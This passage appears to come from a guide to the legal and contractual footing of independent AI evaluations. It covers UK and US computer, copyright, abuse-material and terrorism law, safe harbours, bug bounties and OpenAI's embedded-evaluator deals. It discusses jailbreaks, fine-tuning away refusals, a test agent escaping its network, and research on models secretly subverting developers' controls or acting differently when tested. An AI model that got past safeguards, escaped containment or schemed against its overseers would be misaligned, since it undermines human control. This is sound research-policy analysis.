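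In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*). In a written answer the following February, he described a review that was still under way (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day a Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, 2026).

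The government has since put the reform in its National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was "a genuine turning point". But Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record in May 2026 that the proposal was much narrower than the defence or safe harbour for good-faith research that researchers had hoped for. Until a defence becomes law, an evaluator should plan under the 1990 Act as it stands. Even the version Jarvis promised might not cover much AI testing, because it was for people who find vulnerabilities rather than those who measure what a model knows.

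### Copyright and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, bans people from circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. Petitioners must show that the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, people's ability to make lawful uses of a particular type of work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

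In the 2024 round, supporters of AI researchers asked for an exemption that would let researchers get past protective measures on generative models when studying bias and other harmful output, such as sexually explicit or copyright-infringing material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists the request as Class 4. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*).

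Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. In her view, the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). The Library of Congress, which makes the final decision, followed her recommendation.

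Her reasoning fits the usual case. If OpenAI closes a researcher's account for jailbreaking, an exemption from section 1201 doesn't oblige the company to reopen it or change the contract. The supporters could answer that an exemption would at least remove one legal threat, but it would do so only if jailbreaking were circumvention under section 1201.

The Copyright Office's denial of the exemption is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaking is illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the work fell outside section 1201 and that the denial was not a judgment on the policy behind the research. A model's trained refusals limit what it writes, but they don't block access to a copyrighted file as encryption does. A researcher who broke into a protected area to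 copy hidden weights or code would be much closer to what the law forbids.

Even an exemption modelled on the one for security research might not have covered uninvited tests of hosted models. That exemption applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, and to other computer systems only if the owner or operator has authorised the work.

Section 1201 is rarely a concern with a downloaded model. The developer has released the weights, so there is no access control to bypass, even if fine-tuning away the refusals breaches the licence. The risk would arise if an evaluator extracted encrypted weights from a phone or another product.

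The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. The Copyright Office doesn't automatically reconsider a refused request, so someone has to file a new petition. Anyone hoping for an AI research exemption can check on the Office's website whether someone has petitioned for it.

### Why tests for child abuse material can be crimes

In the UK, it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. An evaluator who gets an image model to produce one has created it, even if she works alone on an offline computer. The law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing an indecent image of a child, but not for making one. Using a downloaded model may increase the risk of committing this offence, since no company's filter will block the image.

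Possessing text can be illegal too. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. An evaluator who tests whether a text-only model such as Llama 3.3 will give grooming advice, and saves its replies, could therefore have to prove that she had a legitimate reason for keeping them.

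The government accepts that these laws get in the way of testing. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" when testing whether models could produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers couldn't find out when their safeguards failed.

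Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or to investigate whether someone has built or adapted it to do so. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for breaking the conditions. An earlier version covered only child abuse material. The final list of offences also includes extreme pornography, intimate images and possessing advice on how to commit abuse. The last of these means ministers could authorise tests of text models as well.

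This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise a tester. They do not seem to have made any regulations yet. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gave AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of future testers. The Act's wording would also allow ministers to authorise a university laboratory. A volunteer without authorisation would gain no protection.

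The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers.

The offence could cover a tampering test on an image model. An evaluator who removes the model's refusals in general has not clearly adapted it to make abuse images. If she fine-tunes it to find out how good it could become at making them, she does almost exactly what the offence describes. Acting to prevent or investigate crime is a defence, but she would have to prove that she did so. The factsheet presents authorised testing as the way for organisations to possess such models lawfully.

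Some related offences took effect on 6 November 2026. They cover pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, of sex between relatives, and of people who are or pretend to be under 16. The law firm PCB Byrne's guide, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that they also apply to AI-generated images if a reasonable person would take the people in them to be real. A legitimate reason is a defence to possession. The testing power lists the strangulation offence but not the other two, although ministers can add to the list.

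American law is less consistent. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the US Constitution protected Steven Anderegg's possession of obscene virtual images at home (LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026)). He had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create sexual images of children. The court relied on two Supreme Court decisions, from 1969 and 2002. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* explains that the ruling is limited to images that don't depict a particular child.

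The decision gives an evaluator very little protection. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, points out that the decision covers only the possession charge, while Anderegg also faces charges of producing and distributing the images. A test that generates images could count as production, and the decision concerns possession at home, not in a university laboratory. A model might also generate an image of a recognisable child without the evaluator intending it.

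Other courts may also rule differently. In a 2025 case about receiving anime images, the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, held that the Constitution does not protect obscene images of children, whether the children are real or fictional (Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*). This doesn't directly conflict with the Anderegg decision, which concerned keeping images at home. A concurring judge in Anderegg thought courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) writes that the constitutional rules behind the Anderegg ruling have no real counterpart in the UK.

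Unless she has specific legal authority, an independent evaluator in either country should leave this subject out of her tests and tell readers that she did. A clean result from her other tests does not show whether the model can produce abuse images.

### Weapons, nuclear secrets and export controls

Most weapons laws target people who make or hold dangerous materials. The US statutes on biological and chemical weapons make it a crime to develop or possess such weapons, and a model's written answer is not a weapon. A separate federal offence covers teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction, or giving them instructions, but only if the offender intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it that way. An evaluator who marks the answers to Plan A and keeps them private doesn't meet that description.

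The UK is stricter about simply having the information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A saved file of detailed answers about making a pathogen more dangerous could qualify, whether the model ran on the evaluator's own machine or a company's. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act expressly recognises academic research as a reasonable excuse.

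A university researcher with an approved protocol is therefore in a much better position than a hobbyist, who might have an equally good motive but would have to persuade a court that it was a reasonable excuse. Multiple-choice questions also help. Plan B is riskier than Plan A because a model without refusals is likely to give fuller answers.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about designing or making nuclear weapons "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers often call it "born secret", because it can be classified even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing any government document. On that reading, an AI model could also produce classified information.

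Courts have not settled how far the US government could enforce this against someone who never had access to secrets. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. An evaluator should get advice from someone who knows these rules before adding nuclear weapon design to her question set. Running the model at home wouldn't help, since the rules apply to the information wherever the model runs.

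Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the US, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people work in the same building. UK controls cover electronic transfers abroad, so emailing a file that contains controlled technology to someone in another country may require a licence.

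Both countries generally exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, so public weights on Hugging Face are unlikely to cause trouble under these rules. A privately fine-tuned version may not count as public, and new, detailed laboratory instructions written by a model may not either. In Plan C, the concern is working attack code, because the controls cover some software for breaking into computers. The US rules make some allowance for reporting vulnerabilities.

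Keeping everything on one machine helps with export controls because the evaluator transfers less, but not once she sends the results to a colleague abroad. Many universities have an export control office, which she should consult before starting an international project.

### The laws applied to the three plans

The ratings below are rough judgments, since courts have decided few cases about AI evaluations. They assume the evaluator uses her own account or hardware, avoids jailbreaks, seals the test network and keeps dangerous answers private. For a hosted model, Plan B means using the company's fine-tuning service.

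| Law | Model | Plan A: biology questions | Plan B: removing refusals | Plan C: simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Hosted | Low | Low | Low, but high if the agent escapes |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Downloaded | Almost none | Almost none | Low, but high if the agent escapes |
| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Hosted | Low, or moderate if the terms ban testing | Low, or moderate if the terms ban testing | As for Plan A, but higher if she publishes attack code |
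| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Downloaded | Almost none | Almost none | Low, but higher if she publishes attack code |
| Section 1201 (US) | Hosted | Low | Low | Low |
| Section 1201 (US) | Downloaded | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Child abuse material laws (US and UK) | Either | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Weapons laws (US) | Either | Low | Low | Not relevant |
| Terrorism Act (UK) | Either | Moderate without a research excuse | Moderate, with fuller answers | Low |
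| Atomic Energy Act (US) | Either | None without nuclear questions | None without nuclear questions | Not relevant |
| Export controls (US and UK) | Hosted | Low | Low | Moderate if she sends attack code abroad |
| Export controls (US and UK) | Downloaded | Low | Moderate if she sends modified weights abroad | Moderate if she sends attack code abroad |

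## Permission open to any good-faith tester: safe harbours and researcher programmes

Even a lawful test can break a company's terms. To address this, the company can promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith or close their accounts. Many companies have made the first promise to people who look for ordinary security flaws. AI developers have been slower to make either promise to people who test what a model can and will do. Most instead offer credits or prize money through programmes that outsiders must apply to join.

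### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for safe harbours in AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They compared the policies of seven developers and drew on their own and their colleagues' experience of testing models. The table shows what they found in early 2024, and "No" means they found nothing of the kind.

| Company | Researcher access | Promise not to sue | Appeal after a suspension |
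|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | For security research and some model safety research | Yes |
| Anthropic | Limited | For security research | No |
| Meta | Yes, by releasing weights | For security research | No |
| Google | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No, but its policy allowed adversarial testing if testers reported the results | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |

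OpenAI added its protection for model safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their promises offer little assurance to a tester whose findings embarrass them.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, an image-generation company, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in its images. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

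This evidence doesn't show how common suspensions were. The team withheld most details to protect the researchers, and spoke only to people who had gone ahead with their work, so the sample excludes anyone who gave up for fear of losing an account. Some who carried on chose safer subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, so the rules may also have influenced which risks researchers studied.

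### Legal and technical safe harbours

Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue testers who follow its rules. It waives any terms that would forbid their research and treats their access as authorised under US computer crime law. The promise covers only the company's own civil claims, so prosecutors could still charge a tester.

Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company promises not to penalise an evaluator's account. Without that promise, she could lose access after 60 of her 100 biology questions, even if she had the legal one. With only the technical promise, she could finish the test and then be sued when she published it.

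In return, Longpre and colleagues would require testers to:

- test only the systems the company has put in scope
- report vulnerabilities promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal
- avoid harming users, disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy
- stop, report and delete their copies if they come across other people's data

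Someone other than the company would need to be able to judge whether a tester had met these conditions. For the legal safe harbour, a court could do this.

The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the test is still running. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, giving their names, affiliations, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they expect to touch on. If the company's systems then flag the account, staff can check whether it belongs to a recognised institution, whether the activity matches the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. The researcher could appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a set time such as 30 days.

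The Knight First Amendment Institute published the team's announcement of the paper and an accompanying open letter in March 2024. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, which asked AI companies for both kinds of safe harbour. The signatories pointed out that security researchers already had voluntary promises from companies, settled norms for disclosure and some protection from the Justice Department, while AI safety researchers had few such protections. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reminded Congress that leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

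### What has changed since

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the paper's authors, repeats the finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It relies on the same review of seven companies, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

OpenAI began protecting model safety research in late January 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues. On the page for its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, it promised safe harbour for research on model issues if researchers followed its rules. But in October 2025 it banned unsolicited safety testing across its products. An evaluator who wants to rely on the promise should check that it still applies and ask OpenAI in writing how it fits with the current usage policies.

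Anthropic now pays for some jailbreaks, but its legal promise is still narrow. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. The May 2026 rules for its public bug bounty also exclude jailbreaks, and they let Anthropic alone decide who is acting in good faith.

Meta tightened its written rules after Longpre and colleagues published their review, adding the ban on circumventing safety measures to its Llama policies. Overall, researchers have gained more ways to report jailbreaks and more money for finding them, but little general permission to look for them.

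### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It is a ready-made promise that HackerOne's customers can adopt, similar to the company's existing text for ordinary security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

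HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is less than a page long, and several of its clauses matter to a risk evaluator.

A company that adopts the safe harbour treats good-faith AI research as authorised activity. This could help protect researchers from criminal charges as well as breach-of-contract claims, because liability under the main computer crime laws in the US and the UK depends on whether access was authorised.

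The promises cover research on an AI system that the company owns or controls, provided the research is "reported to us while this program is active". An evaluator who finds nothing wrong should still send the company a short report, because the company might otherwise argue that the promises never applied to her work.

The company lifts, "on a limited basis", any restriction in its terms of service or acceptable use policy that would interfere with the research. Adopting this text would remove the main obstacle in OpenAI's 2025 policy.

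The company will not sue the tester or report her, even for bypassing the technical measures that protect the system, which would include a jailbreak that gets past a filter. If someone else sues her and she asks for the company's help, it will make known that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

To act in good faith, a tester must look for a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm. The Justice Department's definition covers only security flaws. "Unintended outcome" is broader and plausibly includes a model giving dangerous biology advice, since the developer presumably didn't intend that.

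The tester must also use what she learns mainly to make the system or its users safer. This condition fits some risk evaluations badly, because most victims of a biological attack would not be users of the model, and a paper written to warn governments might not make the product safer. An evaluator could argue that the developer can use her findings to improve its safeguards, but it would be better to settle the point before she starts, and testers can ask about anything unclear under the statement.

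HackerOne says the definition may not cover conduct such as withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, or copying a system or training on it to build a competing product.

**Other companies' systems.** The adopting company can't authorise research on anyone else's AI system, and its promise doesn't bind anyone else.

The text is close to the legal safe harbour of 2024. It is better than what Anthropic offers in one respect, because it doesn't let the company alone decide whether a tester acted in good faith. It is not a technical safe harbour, and an adopting company doesn't promise to keep the tester's account open, hear an appeal or let her publish. Exempting her from the terms removes the company's best reason for closing the account, but an automated system could still close it.

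It is hard to find AI developers that have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no AI developer as an adopter. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne, the field for the AI safe harbour is empty. This doesn't prove that Anthropic refused to adopt it, but the policy excludes jailbreaks, so it offers model testers little in any case. There seems to be no public sign that OpenAI, Google or Meta has adopted the safe harbour either. CyberScoop reports that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so an evaluator can quickly check a company's profile for one.

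### What a safe harbour can do for open weights

An evaluator who runs a downloaded model on her own machine has no account to lose, which is one reason Llama models were popular with the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to. To run Plan B, the tampering test, she needs an exception to the licence, which a promise to protect testers' accounts would not give her.

HackerOne's text might supply that exception. If Meta adopted it, the exemption from "Acceptable Use Policies" would seem to cover the circumvention ban in the Llama policy. However, the text applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. Meta may own rights in the weights, but it doesn't control a copy on a university's server, and it is arguable whether that copy is Meta's system. A sentence in the licence permitting good-faith testing would be clearer, though models under Apache 2.0 or MIT licences don't need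 one.

Meta's 2024 promise would not have covered Plan B, because it applied to privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as leaks of its training data.

A researcher who tests a model through an outside host needs permission from both the developer and the host, because the developer's promise doesn't bind the host. If Meta agreed to jailbreak tests of Muse Spark Open and a researcher ran them through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon could still close her account under its own terms.

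### Researcher programmes and bug bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detail about their schemes. The table draws on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and the rules and announcements for each bounty.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it offers or covers | Refusal and withdrawal | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
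| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for a year | OpenAI reviews applications each quarter; usage policies still apply | No special limit in the FAQ |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | OpenAI considers other harmful flaws case by case | Not covered in the announcement |
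| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Applicants OpenAI selects | Universal jailbreaks in biology, for $50,000 | OpenAI chooses the testers | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Usually $1,000 of API credits | Anthropic may refuse for any reason; usage policy still applies | No special limit in the help page |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Universal jailbreaks in biology, for up to $35,000 | Anthropic chooses the testers | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed jailbreaks |
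| Anthropic public bug bounty | Anyone who follows the rules and is not under US sanctions | Security flaws in Anthropic's systems | Anthropic alone judges good faith | Only after Anthropic confirms in writing |

The credit programmes fund research but do not authorise anything the usage policies forbid. Anthropic says that participants get no exemption and that its staff will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. OpenAI also holds participants to its usage policies, but it invites those who think they were suspended by mistake to appeal. Both companies sell API access to ordinary customers, so a rejected applicant can pay to use the same models under the same rules.

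Anthropic can grant exemptions, but only to researchers who already work closely with one of its employees. The researcher asks that employee to start an internal approval process, after which the company labels her account. Longpre and colleagues complained about access that depends on personal contacts in 2024, when many researchers believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programmes.

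The bounties come closer to authorising adversarial tests, but only of narrow kinds. OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks, leaving them to occasional private campaigns. The bounty does reward, among other things, finding hidden text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned one of the private campaigns into the ongoing Bio Bounty and doubled the top reward. Testers must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of questions.

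Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted testers free access to a version of the model with the same filters as the latest public one, and a set of harmful biology questions to try to make it answer. Testers may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose the questions, the filters, anything about the models, or any jailbreak they find.

Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works but is harder to justify once the company has fixed the problem, although the same jailbreak might still work on a competitor's model. An independent evaluator usually tests a model so that people outside the company can learn the result, and a bounty under a non-disclosure agreement doesn't guarantee that they will. If she signs and then publishes her own study of Claude's biology safeguards the following year, she may also have to show that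 none of it came from the programme.

Bounties also pay only for success. A team that tries for a month to break a filter and fails has learned something valuable about it, but neither company's announcement provides for paying the team or publishing the result.

OpenAI has a separate route for biologists who need the model to answer more of their questions. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation proves its identity and describes its work. Biosecurity is an approved use, so the scheme might suit a laboratory running Plan A. However, the approved uses are mostly about doing science with the model, and measuring refusals may not count as biology research, so a laboratory should ask whether it does. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the organisation must cover certain third-party claims if someone uses its access in a way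 that breaks the terms.

Google's AI bounty excluded jailbreaks when it began. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. This reasoning is fair for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but much weaker for one that produces instructions for making a pathogen, because the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. The post is from the programme's early days, so testers would need to check the current scope.

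Google also places students and fellows on its research teams for several months, and Meta funds outside work through grants and academic partnerships, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Fellows who work inside Google's teams aren't independent evaluators of Google. A grant from Meta wouldn't by itself lift the Llama licence's bans, so a grant holder pursuing Plan B should get an exception written into the grant agreement.

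### Objections to safe harbours

Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a tester did, which can be checked afterwards, so anyone who used a model's answers to hurt people couldn't claim it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because someone planning an attack has little fear of a lawsuit over terms of service anyway.

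This answer is weaker for the technical safe harbour. If a company leaves a suspicious account open while it works out who the owner is, an attacker may get what they want in the meantime. Registering testers in advance and keeping the filters on for them both reduce this risk.

Another worry is that dangerous findings will leak. Klyman and colleagues answer that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and they claim that safety testing adds no safety risks. That claim goes too far, because a laboratory that has collected 70 correct answers about dangerous pathogens has created a file that someone could steal. In the paper itself, they are more careful and ask for empirical work on how the benefits compare with the risk of misuse.

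The usual 90 days of confidentiality also suit findings about hosted models better than findings about open-weight ones. A company can use the time to fix a filter on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so publishing on day 91 is about as risky as publishing on day one. Evaluators of open models do better to publish scores and keep dangerous answers and detailed methods private permanently.

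The last objection is that vetting applicants takes a lot of work. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for credits in a week and doesn't reply to those it rejects. Longpre and colleagues would hand the vetting to universities, non-profits and public bodies such as the US National AI Research Resource, which already shares developers' credits with researchers. Each organisation would approve its own testers and take responsibility for any misuse of its API keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data.

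A university that has to answer for misuse may be as cautious as the company was. The arrangement also leaves out hobbyists, who have nobody to vouch for them. A company can offer the legal safe harbour to everyone, because it has to examine a tester's conduct only if a dispute arises. The technical safe harbour will probably remain limited to people with an institution behind them.

These replies haven't persuaded many companies. In a 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they would change nothing until the government required it. The memo proposed extending the safe harbour in a social media bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to cover research on generative AI.

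### Clearing Plan C with a hosted model

Suppose a small university group wants to run Plan C, the simulated network attack, on a leading model from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the bounties fits, because the group wants to measure how far the model gets through a 32-step attack. The bounties pay for jailbreaks or for security holes in the companies' systems, and the jailbreak bounties are about biology.

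A credit programme would help pay for testing. AISI estimates that a run on Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so a $1,000 grant would cover ten runs ($850) on one model at that price. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December and expects to pay successful applicants four to six weeks after each review ends, so a group that applied in April might not receive its credits until August.

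Getting the credits doesn't settle whether the test is allowed. Plan C is especially likely to attract attention because, for hours at a time, nearly everything the model writes will look like part of an attack. Anthropic measures violations across an organisation and advises research groups to share a single account, so colleagues on unrelated projects could lose access too.

The group should therefore ask for written permission before the first run. At Anthropic, the clearest route is through an employee who already collaborates with the group. Without one, the group can still write to the company, but it should not count on a reply. When Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy, they heard nothing. A useful request would give the account, the exact model and the dates, describe the sealed network, and ask the company to agree in writing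 to:

- exempt the test from the clauses that might forbid it, naming each one
- contact the group before suspending the account
- say whether the group may repeat a request that the model refuses
- raise the usage limits enough for ten long runs
- let the group publish its results, after an agreed delay if necessary

For the strongest cyber models, the group may also have to register as an organisation. Registration is separate from permission to test, and the group should get both.

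If the simulated network runs on rented servers, the group also needs to check the cloud company's rules, because the AI developer can't give permission for the cloud company. If the agent escapes and breaks into someone else's computer, no promise from OpenAI or Anthropic would protect the group against that computer's owner, so someone should watch the runs and be able to cut the connection.

If the company refuses or never answers, the group can instead run Plan C on GLM-5.2, on a server it controls. The MIT licence already permits the test, and the group can check its results against those AISI has published. It would have a sound result for an open model but still not know how the hosted model performs.

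## Evaluators chosen by the developer or required by law

A few organisations can test a company's models without a safe harbour or a research grant because the company has invited them. Their permission comes from a contract that names them, so nobody else can rely on it. If OpenAI gives METR access to a training run, an equally skilled university group learns only what METR may publish.

Developers used to invite outside testers mostly just before a release. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access that ordinary customers don't get, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of the work (METR, 2026).

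Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external tests come too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is using it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy in use, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Apollo proposes embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the first two points are hard to dispute. They also apply to open-weight models, because the weights don't show how the developer used or monitored the model before publishing it.

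### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, but each evaluator gets only what it and OpenAI agree its evaluation needs.

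The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Whom it may speak to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Staff OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redactions |
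| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | Not specified | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
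| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, with few details given | Not specified, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience | Findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo Research has published the most about the terms it works under. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. The team wants to find out whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

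For this work, OpenAI will let Apollo question intermediate versions of models and read their reasoning and rewards from training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad.

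The rule on conversations is stricter than the one on documents. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a narrower subject, a single training run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

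Transluce has about six weeks, and another eight are planned for early 2027. Its access should then extend to more models and to how OpenAI uses test results when deciding on a release.

Goodfire least fits the description of an independent evaluator. Its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. If OpenAI pays for it, Goodfire is a second-party evaluator. But Goodfire doesn't seem to be simply after OpenAI's money. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

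### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If someone outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with concerns might reasonably stay silent.

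Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The largest gap, in thezvi's view, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

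The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but the pilot doesn't provide the employee-like access Altman promised. Evaluators need permission to speak to most staff and can't read their messages. The agreements are still better than testing through an API, because they give evaluators access to unreleased models and training records that no paying customer can see.

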